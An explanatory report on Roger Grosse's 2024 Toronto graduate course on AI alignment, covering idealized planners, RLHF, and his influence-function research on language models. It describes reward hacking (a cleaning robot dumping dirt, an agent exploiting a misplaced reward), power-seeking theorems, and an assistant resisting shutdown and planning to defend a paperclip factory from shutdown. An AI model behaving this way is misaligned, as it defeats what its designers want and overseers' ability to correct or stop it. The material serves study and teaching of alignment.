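# Roger Grosse's graduate course on AI alignment at the University of Toronto

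## The course, its teacher and what the records show

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want and value. Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, taught a graduate course on it in the winter term of 2024, listed as csc2547, "Topics in Machine Learning: AI Alignment". Few universities offered such a course at the time. Grosse had by then also joined Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude language models, and he still works at both. Roughly the first half of the course covered idealized models of very capable agents, and the second half covered practical techniques for language models.

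Grosse taught the course in winter 2024, not in 2023 as some accounts say. The list of past courses on his University of Toronto page includes it once, under winter 2024, and shows no courses between then and winter 2022. Toronto's winter term starts in January, and the arrangements for the course were provisional until January 8. The date is easy to get wrong because Grosse spent a sabbatical at Anthropic in 2023 and published his paper on tracing a language model's behaviour back to its training data that year.

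### Format and assignments

According to the University of Toronto (2024) course page, the class met on Mondays from 10:10 a.m. to 1:00 p.m. in the Ontario Institute for Studies in Education building. Grosse booked three hours in case discussion ran over, but didn't plan to fill them every week. Students had two written homeworks, a paper presentation and a final project. Different instructors use the course code, CSC2547, for different subjects. In its calendar entry (University of Toronto, *CSC2547H*), the graduate school describes a course built on discussing recent research papers and recommends at least one earlier course in machine learning.

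Where the published literature covered a topic well, Grosse ran a seminar in which students presented papers and the class discussed them. His examples were robustness (whether a model keeps behaving well when given unusual or hostile inputs) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations the parts of a neural network carry out). He lectured on everything else because alignment had developed mostly outside universities, and many of its founding ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers would find hard to absorb or evaluate. He used conventional research papers where he could and offered advice on reading the other sources. He thanked students "for being the guinea pigs" and told them that most of the lecture topics had never been part of a course like this one.

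Grosse also acknowledged that he could not teach settled research habits, because the field had none yet. Computer scientists usually study existing systems, but this work meant judging and reducing the risks of systems that nobody had built and whose design nobody knew. He thought this required skills his students had not spent years acquiring, and he said he was still working out how to do it himself.

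Grosse said that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the fifth time anyone had taught alignment as a regular course at a major university, and that all but one of the other courses were less than six months old. He did not name the others, but at least two courses fit the description. Elad Hazan, in *Teaching*, lists an advanced seminar on AI safety and alignment at Princeton in fall 2023, and Daniel Brown (2023), in *Course Syllabus*, describes a course on human-AI alignment at the University of Utah for the same term. It is unknown whether Grosse had either in mind.

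### The machine-learning terms

Both the course and Grosse's research assume some vocabulary that a newcomer will need.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Large networks have billions of them. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a passage. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A chatbot writes by picking a token, adding it to the passage and running the computation again.

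The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model is doing, so lower is better. For a language model the usual choice is

$$L = -\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. If it gave the token only one chance in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Training aims to bring down the average of this number over a very large amount of text.

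To do that, the training program needs to know which way to move each parameter. The *gradient* supplies this: it is a list, with one entry per parameter, of how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. Writing $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $\eta$ for the step size, one update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

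Training repeats this update many times on different batches of text. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and a person can rarely tell what a single parameter means. These are a large part of why it's hard to explain a model's actions.

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. *Fine-tuning* is further training on much less data to shape how the model behaves, for example by teaching it to answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Both stages adjust the same parameters with the same kind of update, but they use different data and different scoring criteria.

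*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has many competing definitions. Grosse used a fairly modest one in his course, which was a single system that can act competently across a broad range of domains. He thought chatbots built on language models were arguably a primitive example already. He was less sure how well the word "alignment" suits them. The term suggests a system with motives that could match or fail to match human values, and he told students that one of the things the field had to find out was whether language models are enough like that.

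### Grosse's career and his two posts

Grosse came to alignment from the study of how neural networks learn. The Vector Institute's *Roger Grosse* profile lists a first degree in symbolic systems and a master's in computer science from Stanford, followed by a doctorate at MIT under Bill Freeman and Josh Tenenbaum and a postdoctoral post at Toronto. The Institute for Advanced Study dates his doctorate to 2014 and his appointment as an assistant professor at Toronto to 2016. He is a founding member of the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research, and has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a national research chair, since 2017. CIFAR's *Roger Grosse* page records its renewal in 2023. He also helped to create Metacademy, a website that maps which machine-learning concepts depend on which others, so that learners can plan what to study.

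Grosse describes most of his research as an effort to understand training dynamics, or how a network's parameters and behaviour change during training. He has used that understanding to speed up training, improve networks' performance on unseen data, estimate their uncertainty better, and automate the choice of settings such as the step size $\eta$ above. Part of this research concerns second-order methods, which take account of how the gradient changes as the parameters move. His later work on influence functions is based on the same mathematics. He taught a graduate course on training dynamics in the winters of 2021 and 2022.

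In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse* page, written while he was still an assistant professor, Grosse called his research style "theory-driven empiricism" and said that he intended to focus on safety as much as he could. The interests he now lists are practical: finding which training examples were responsible when an AI system does something surprising, assuring the safety of systems capable of strategic deception, getting reliable information out of models that people do not fully trust, and efficiently removing dangerous information from a model after training.

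Grosse joined Anthropic's alignment team during his 2023 sabbatical, according to the page for the University of Toronto's *What Now?* podcast. In 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a Toronto research centre, named him to one of its two chairs. The institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024) gives the term as five years from July 1, 2024, which was after the alignment course had ended. The other chair went to David Duvenaud, a Toronto colleague who was also working with Anthropic. Duvenaud has since finished what the institute's *Who We Are* page calls an extended sabbatical at Anthropic. Grosse is still at the company as a member of technical staff on its Alignment Science team, where he works on training data attribution, which means finding which training examples contributed to a model's behaviour.

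Grosse holds a chair in technology and society at a public university and also works at Anthropic, which builds and sells the kind of system he studies. He almost certainly held that job while he was teaching the course, since he joined in 2023 and the institute described him as working there in mid-2024. He has been open about the arrangement, and it probably helped him run experiments on models larger than most academic groups can train. It also gives him a stake in how people judge Anthropic and its safety research, so his statements about either deserve to be read with that in mind.

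Grosse said in the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* that academic researchers can ask more fundamental questions than those at companies. They can also take on research that "might not be directly on a company's critical path" but would help safety efforts at many organizations.

### What survives of the course, and who has used it

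The public record of the course consists mainly of Grosse's description of its aims and themes, along with the practical details and assignments. He kept some material, such as the homework solutions, on Quercus, the university's internal teaching site. No week-by-week reading list or collection of student projects has been found. These gaps matter more for the lectures than for the seminars. The main published papers on robustness or interpretability are easy to find, and a reader could use them to guess fairly well what the students presented. But for the lectures Grosse selected and arranged scattered material himself, and a list of themes isn't enough to reconstruct his choices. We can safely say that he taught the topics he named in his description, but not that his students read a particular paper on them.

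He does not seem to have taught the course again. The University of Toronto's *2024-2025 Fall/Winter Graduate Course Timetables* (2024) list him as teaching two sections of Neural Networks and Deep Learning in winter 2025, and the preliminary schedule for the following year does not list him. In winter 2026, the code csc2547 was used for Sushant Sachdeva's course on formalized mathematics and language models. The 2026–27 schedule, in the University of Toronto's *Summer 2026 Timetable* (2026), lists neither a course by Grosse nor one called AI Alignment. A few classes on it still have no instructor, but they are on other subjects.

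Grosse's colleague Chris Maddison covered some of the subject in a lecture for a winter 2025 Toronto course on large models (*Safety*, 2025). Maddison presented AI safety as a young field that ranges from safety engineering to philosophy and deals with cases where people do not trust their own preferences or cannot test a model without causing harm.

When Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked in an online forum thread for ideas for a graduate course on AI safety, two replies mentioned Grosse's course as a similar one. There's no sign that Barak borrowed from it. He told contributors that he had never managed to teach from someone else's material and did not intend to adopt any existing curriculum whole. Much more material is public from the Harvard course than from Grosse's. Barak released the first lecture's video and slides, along with an opening homework, when he announced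 the course in *CS 2881* (2025), and he later put all the lectures online with written notes.

The clearest later use of Grosse's course is in Mathematics for AI Safety, a University of Toronto graduate course that the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich is teaching in fall 2026 at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. The institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) page lists Grosse's AI Alignment under "Lecture notes from similar courses", along with Barak's course and one by Lionel Levine at Cornell. The heading may mean that some of Grosse's notes are in circulation, or Liokumovich may be using it for course websites in general.

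The two syllabuses overlap a good deal. Liokumovich covers scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers. Grosse covered both in the second half of his course. Liokumovich also gives a week to mathematical models of agency, a subject close to that of Grosse's first half, but that week comes tenth, after the weeks on how language models learn and how attackers break them.

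## What the course taught: idealized agents and language models

Grosse named two of the idealized models in the first half of his course: the optimal planner, which always picks the actions with the highest expected total reward, and universal induction, an idealized way of learning to predict. Since his lecture notes have not turned up, all the worked examples below, for both halves of the course, come from the wider literature or were made up for this report. He may have taught the topics quite differently.

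### Optimal planners

In this kind of model, an agent moves between situations, or *states*, by taking actions, and it receives a reward $r_t$ at each time step $t$. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The expected discounted reward of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 as much. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over anything that happens by chance. An optimal planner follows whichever policy makes $V^\pi$ largest.

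Such a planner can score highly and still produce a bad result if its reward differs from what its designers want, a problem called *reward misspecification*. Russell and Norvig warned in *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) that if designers score a cleaning agent on how much dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in more dirt to clean.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each unit of dirt it collects, the room holds 3 units, every action takes one step, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the robot cleans the room and stops, it scores $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. If it can also tip one unit back onto the floor, for no reward, then after cleaning the room it can tip out a unit, collect it on the next step, and repeat this forever. That adds $0.9^4 + 0.9^6 + \dots$, or about 3.45, for a total of about 6.16. The optimal planner therefore leaves the floor dirty every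 other step indefinitely, although the designers wanted it clean.

That reward was plainly bad, but even a nearly correct reward can produce behaviour that is not nearly correct, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) showed. Its example, which *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) works through for students, has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large positive reward. The agent has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and after each visit to the goal it faces another long wait. Its score is its average reward per step.

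Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1,000 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 999, or roughly 9.8 a step. Suppose the designers then notice that the intermediate state leads somewhere good and give it a reward of 50. Under their reward function, a circuit earns about 10.3 a step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 50 a step. So the planner stays there forever, and its true score is −1 a step, the worst any policy can do. The designers' mistake was to reward a means as if it were an end. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight mistake of this kind has the same result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The theorem shows that small errors can end in disaster, but because those conditions are extreme, it doesn't show that they usually do.

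### Universal induction

A planner also has to predict what its actions will lead to. Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is an idealized method for learning to predict anything that a computer program could generate. It considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far and gives short programs more weight. For a string of data $x$ and a general-purpose computer $U$, the total weight is

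$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. (Strictly, the sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to another one already on the list.) To predict the next symbol, the method compares the total weights of the programs that predict each possibility.

A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 13-bit program has a weight of 1/8,192, so the shorter one has eight times the weight. If only these two still fit the data and they disagree about the next symbol, the method gives a probability of 8/9 to the shorter program's prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the method discards the shorter program and uses the longer one.

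In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defended the method as an answer to the old philosophical problem of how to reason from past cases to new ones. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter combined the method with an optimal planner to define an idealized agent that learns about its world and acts in it.

No computer can carry out the method exactly. Finding out which programs fit the data requires running them, and some will run forever without printing another symbol. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of these in advance. A second argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, shows that a different design would not help, because no computable method can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence in which each symbol is the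 one to which the predictor gave the lower probability, so the predictor does badly at every step.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) generalizes Putnam's argument. He also questions whether the method justifies a preference for simple explanations and whether it is a sensible ideal for machine learning. One difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A program that takes 10 bits in one language might take 40 in another, which would reverse the 8-to-1 odds above.

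Universal induction offers another way to look at misspecified rewards. Suppose a robot receives a reward whenever a camera shows a clean floor. The hypothesis that clean floors produce the reward and the hypothesis that clean images produce it fit the data equally well until something covers the lens. Until then, universal induction favours whichever hypothesis takes fewer bits to write down, regardless of which one the designers intended.

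### The case for and against idealized models

No language model is an optimal planner or a universal inductor, and Grosse told his students that future systems would differ from these ideals in crucial ways. He argued that idealized models are still useful because one can often say precisely how they would behave, then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. For example, if the cleaning robot's discount is cut from 0.9 to 0.1, it still dumps dirt, because it gets no reward for stopping. Slides from the University of Washington suggest a large penalty for dumping dirt. With the discount back at 0.9, any penalty above 0.9 per unit stops the behaviour, since collecting the unit one step later is worth only 0.9. But the penalty only helps if the designers foresee that the robot might dump dirt.

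Grosse made a related point at a Toronto panel in September 2024, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel*. He said that the early reasoning about AI risk came from philosophy, although many people trace public concern about it to science fiction. He added that people can devise thought experiments about a future system even when there is no data on it and nobody knows how it will work. His example was an AI whose actions all serve a specific role.

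Thought experiments can mislead even when the mathematics is right. The best-known theorems about optimal planners, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concern power, defined roughly as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a simplified case, a planner can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. If three different rewards are randomly assigned to the shutdown state and the two room states, a sufficiently patient planner shuts down only when shutdown has the highest reward, which happens one time in three. Turner and colleagues proved far more general versions and conjectured that optimal planners would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

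Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the assumptions, much as Grosse recommends. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most planners would now enter Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states isn't a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that we learn little about the rewards an agent will really have by averaging over reshuffled ones, and that wanting to keep one's options open is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. These are good objections to the counting argument, but they don't apply to the cleaning robot, because its behaviour follows from one particular reward.

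Experiments give a mixed picture of how well the planner describes real models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. Four of the five authors had ties to Anthropic, Grosse's employer. They generally gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

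$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is measured as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes have no consistent direction. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy.

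This counts against treating today's models as relentless planners. But the models Hägele and colleagues tested date from 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. The tasks also had well-defined right answers, so there was little reward misspecification to find. Hägele and colleagues expect that where the training objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes older experiments that support that worry. Researchers trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, and the true reward fell in five cases. In four cases, the change came suddenly as the agents became more capable. Those agents were imperfect learners, so a system doesn't have to be an optimal planner to exploit a bad reward.

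Grosse had already told his students that he was unsure how well the idea of alignment fits language models. In the abstract for an October 2024 talk, on the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series* page, he wrote that the classical arguments about catastrophic risk used long-horizon planners that seem to have little to do with current language models. He also offered a hypothesis about how those arguments might come to apply to language models. In his account, pretraining makes complex behaviours more compressible, so that a short description can specify them. This would make it easier for an evolutionary search, which keeps whatever variations score well, to reach such behaviours gradually. His examples included reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) and consequentialism (choosing actions by their results).

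### Learning a reward from people

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers try to learn one from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

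$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other answer's.

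The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximize is the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the new model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the new model has become 100 times as likely to give an answer, that answer loses about 0.46 points.

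The penalty matters because the learned reward is only an estimate, and it is most reliable for answers like the ones people compared. As training continues, the language model moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and past some point the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. If raters slightly preferred longer answers, for instance, the model can keep raising its score by making answers longer than is useful. MIT's *Week 2* curriculum warns that systems trained on human feedback can still exploit shortcuts and optimize appearances. A larger $\beta$ limits the damage, but it also limits what the model can learn and doesn't correct the reward.

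Van Roy describes an early example from work by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017), who popularized this way of learning rewards. People compared clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped. Van Roy's explanation is that people choose clips partly for what they expect to happen next, while the standard method assumes they judge only what happens in the clip. The reward model therefore assigned reward to the climb itself, much like the designers who gave the intermediate state a reward of 50. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed correcting this by adding an estimate of the future reward available from the clip's final state, so that the method can learn separately what people want and what they think leads to it.

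### Looking inside, resisting attack and supervising hard tasks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's inner computations, which could in principle reveal a bad goal that doesn't show in the model's answers. They typically look for a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent a concept, then alter the pattern and check whether the output changes as expected. The field has made real progress, but Lee Sharkey and colleagues, whom Thorstad cites, found in 2025 that even current systems remain hard to interpret. Grosse's work on influence functions falls between this approach and purely behavioural tests, since it traces a model's behaviour to training examples.

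Robust harmlessness means that a model keeps refusing dangerous requests even when someone works hard to get around its training. That training covers a limited range of requests, and an attacker can look for requests outside it. The spring 2025 syllabus for Princeton POLARIS Lab's *COS 598A* covers both how to prevent deliberate misuse and how to find the limits of a defence. Randomness makes those limits harder to find. Hägele and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently on nearly every attempt to one question about being disconnected. That was a test question, not an attack, but the result shows that one reassuring answer proves little. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in a hundred, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

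Scalable oversight is for work that is too hard to check by hand, such as a very long program. Van Roy outlines several ways to use AI for this. A model can choose between two results and give a short reason, so a person only has to agree or disagree. In *debate*, two models argue over which result is better and a person judges the argument. People can also write down principles and have a model check results against them. All of these can fail if the AI helpers are wrong in the same way. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. This suggests that using many copies of one AI judge would not remove its consistent mistakes. Using different models may help less than hoped, because Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that capable models increasingly make similar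 errors.

### Combining different people's preferences

RLHF also assumes a single set of preferences to learn. Grosse's course covered ways to combine language models with social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. By contrast, Stanford University's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, which also tries to formalize the behaviour of future systems, explicitly leaves out conflicts between people's preferences.

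Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each preference has a two-to-one majority. To match all three majorities, a reward model would need $r(A) > r(B)$, $r(B) > r(C)$ and $r(C) > r(A)$. The first two inequalities imply that $r(A) > r(C)$, which contradicts the third, so no set of scores will work, however much data the developers collect.

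The pairwise loss still has a minimum in this case. If the raters compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters divided two to one. The second stage of RLHF therefore doesn't favour any of the three. The drift penalty keeps their relative probabilities where they were, so the answer the starting model was most likely to give remains the most likely, even though the raters' comparisons didn't favour it overall.

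The winter 2025 reading list for the University of Waterloo's *CS886* includes two alternatives. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer, which at least records disagreement. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. Neither approach removes the circular preferences. With three answers and three equally matched raters, someone still has to choose a rule for breaking the tie, such as drawing lots.

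## Influence functions: tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

In the months before the course, Grosse's main alignment research was on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. It is unclear whether he taught them in the course. His overview, the University of Toronto's *About This Course*, lists mechanistic interpretability but not influence functions, and no reading list is available to check.

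When a chatbot asks not to be shut down, it may be copying a passage from its training data, imitating a type of character, or reasoning that shutdown would stop it from reaching a goal. The answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In the December 2023 talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) added that a deceptive model might choose its answers to mislead people. Mechanistic interpretability might reveal the right explanation, but he considered it a very ambitious goal, so he proposed starting with the training examples that influenced an answer.

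### Deriving the estimate

Measuring an example's effect directly means training the model twice, with and without the example, which takes far too much computation for a large language model. Influence functions avoid the second training run by using a derivative to estimate the effect. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on an analysis, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017.

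Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimize it. Now give an example $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the best parameters become

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ has the same effect as adding one copy of $z$ to the data. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

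$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to 0 gives

$$H \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient of $J$ changes with each parameter. The example's gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian then shrinks the push in directions where small parameter changes would greatly worsen the fit to the rest of the data, and enlarges it where they would barely affect the fit.

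Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to 100 points with a mean of 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The best fit is the mean, and $H$ is 1. For a new point at 5, the gradient is $2 - 5 = -3$, so the derivative of $\theta$ with respect to $\epsilon$ is 3. Adding the point once corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/100$, which gives an estimate of 2.03. The exact answer is $205/101$, or about 2.0297. With only 2 original points, $\epsilon$ would be 1/2 and the estimate would be 3.5, but the exact answer would be 3.0. The formula extends a straight line from the current solution, so it is only accurate when the new example is a small part of the data.

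To study behaviour, one needs the effect on an output as well as on the parameters. For a language model, a convenient measure is $f(\theta)$, the log-probability of a particular completion given its prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on it is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

An influence of 0.1 means that one more copy of the example would multiply the completion's probability by about $e^{0.1}$, or 1.11.

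### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Older methods used repeated approximations to avoid writing it out, but these could take thousands of steps for each query, and nobody had reported results for a network with more than 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) reported results for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

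They approximated the Hessian with a method called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It grew out of K-FAC, which James Martens and Grosse had published in 2015 as a way to speed up training. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller table. That still leaves a great deal to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its table would have a trillion entries. K-FAC builds this table from two much smaller ones:

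$$H_\ell \approx A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}.$$

$A$ records how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of one table multiplies the whole of the other. Each small table has a million entries, and inverting both is enough to invert the large one. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along each of the million directions that the small tables define, so in this example it uses about three million numbers instead of a trillion.

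The training gradients also take a lot of computation. Computing them for the whole pretraining collection would take as much as pretraining itself, and a separate search for every query would repeat that work. Grosse and colleagues first tried a keyword filter that kept the 10,000 sequences with the most relevant token overlap. This biased the results because it could exclude passages with a similar meaning but different words. So they searched unfiltered text instead and compared each training gradient with many queries at once.

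The queries' gradients had to fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues compressed each table of query gradients to rank 32, meaning a sum of 32 patterns, each made from one column and one row of numbers. A 1,000 by 1,000 table then needs 64,000 numbers instead of a million, and the influence scores hardly changed. According to Grosse, this let them run queries in batches of about 50.

### What the formula estimates

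The derivation assumes that training finds a single best set of parameters. In a large network, many settings fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Juhan Bae, one of Grosse's students, had shown with others in 2022 that influence functions often fail to predict the result of retraining for these reasons. The formula more closely tracks a quantity they called the *proximal Bregman response function*. To compute it, one starts from the parameters $\theta^s$ at which training stopped and minimizes

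$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2.$$

$D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction, and the last term penalizes changes to the parameters. The solution is a nearby model that fits $z$ slightly better and otherwise behaves much as before. Its derivative at $\epsilon = 0$ has the same form as the earlier one,

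$$-(G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^s),$$

where $G$ is a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters.

In the example with 100 points, suppose training stopped at 1.8. Adding the point at 5 and training to the end would give 2.0297, but most of that change would come from finishing the training. With $\lambda$ at 0, the proximal response is $(1.8 + 0.05)/1.01$, or about 1.832, a shift of 0.032 that is due only to the new point.

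Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the proximal response on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the standard iterative method and far faster for several queries. Both were better than comparing gradients without the Hessian. This confirms that EK-FAC computes the proximal response reasonably well, but not that the proximal response matches what happens in real training.

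### What the 2023 searches found

The main experiments used four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. Many of the queries were answers from an early version of Anthropic's assistant.

Influence was heavy-tailed, with a few sequences mattering far more than the rest. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But no single sequence came close to explaining an answer. Scores above 0.1 were rare for the largest model, and none of the eight queries plotted had a sequence with a score above 1. The researchers also found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence, apart from famous quotations. When they deliberately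 tested six well-known passages, the top results always contained the exact text, so the method can detect at least obvious memorization.

The most consistent finding was that larger models drew on passages with a similar meaning, while the smallest mostly drew on passages with the same words.

| Answer under study | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
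|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to consent to shutdown | Unrelated passages containing words such as "continue" and "existing" | A scene with the computer HAL from a science-fiction novel; a man struggling to survive in a desert |
| A "superintelligent" plan for making paperclips | The word "paper" repeated over and over | Articles about catastrophic risks from AI |
| A sum about a girl selling clips | A legal dispute over clips on an elevator | Worked mathematical problems |

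Some of the published examples ranked second, third or fourth on their lists. Grosse and colleagues also set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, though they didn't know whether these were errors. But the contrast doesn't depend only on their own reading, since crowdworkers who knew little about the experiment judged most of the top sequences relevant to their queries.

The paperclip plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down, as an optimal planner might. The searches suggest that the model was instead imitating its training data, since many of the influential articles discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a well-known thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense. Grosse also said that asking the assistant about staplers did not produce a similar plan. Both findings favour imitation over planning, but the paper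 acknowledges that the evidence is weak, because if a model had learned to plan from a great many examples, no single one would stand out in the searches. Imitation isn't necessarily harmless. Grosse pointed out that once a model has expressed a wish to avoid shutdown, those words can affect its later reasoning and actions.

Grosse and colleagues also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the ten English sequences that had scored highest for each original query. In the smallest model, these sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size, and Grosse said in his talk that it was equally strong across languages at 52 billion parameters.

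### Word order and the reversal curse

One result, about word order, reflected much less well on the models. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential training sequences consistently mentioned the office before the name. That might have reflected how people usually write, so Grosse and colleagues made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence that various training sentences would have. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, to about the same level as when everything except the name was deleted. In that order, the relation between the office and the name apparently contributed almost nothing.

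Translation showed the same pattern. One influential sequence of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Putting the Mandarin first reduced the score to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

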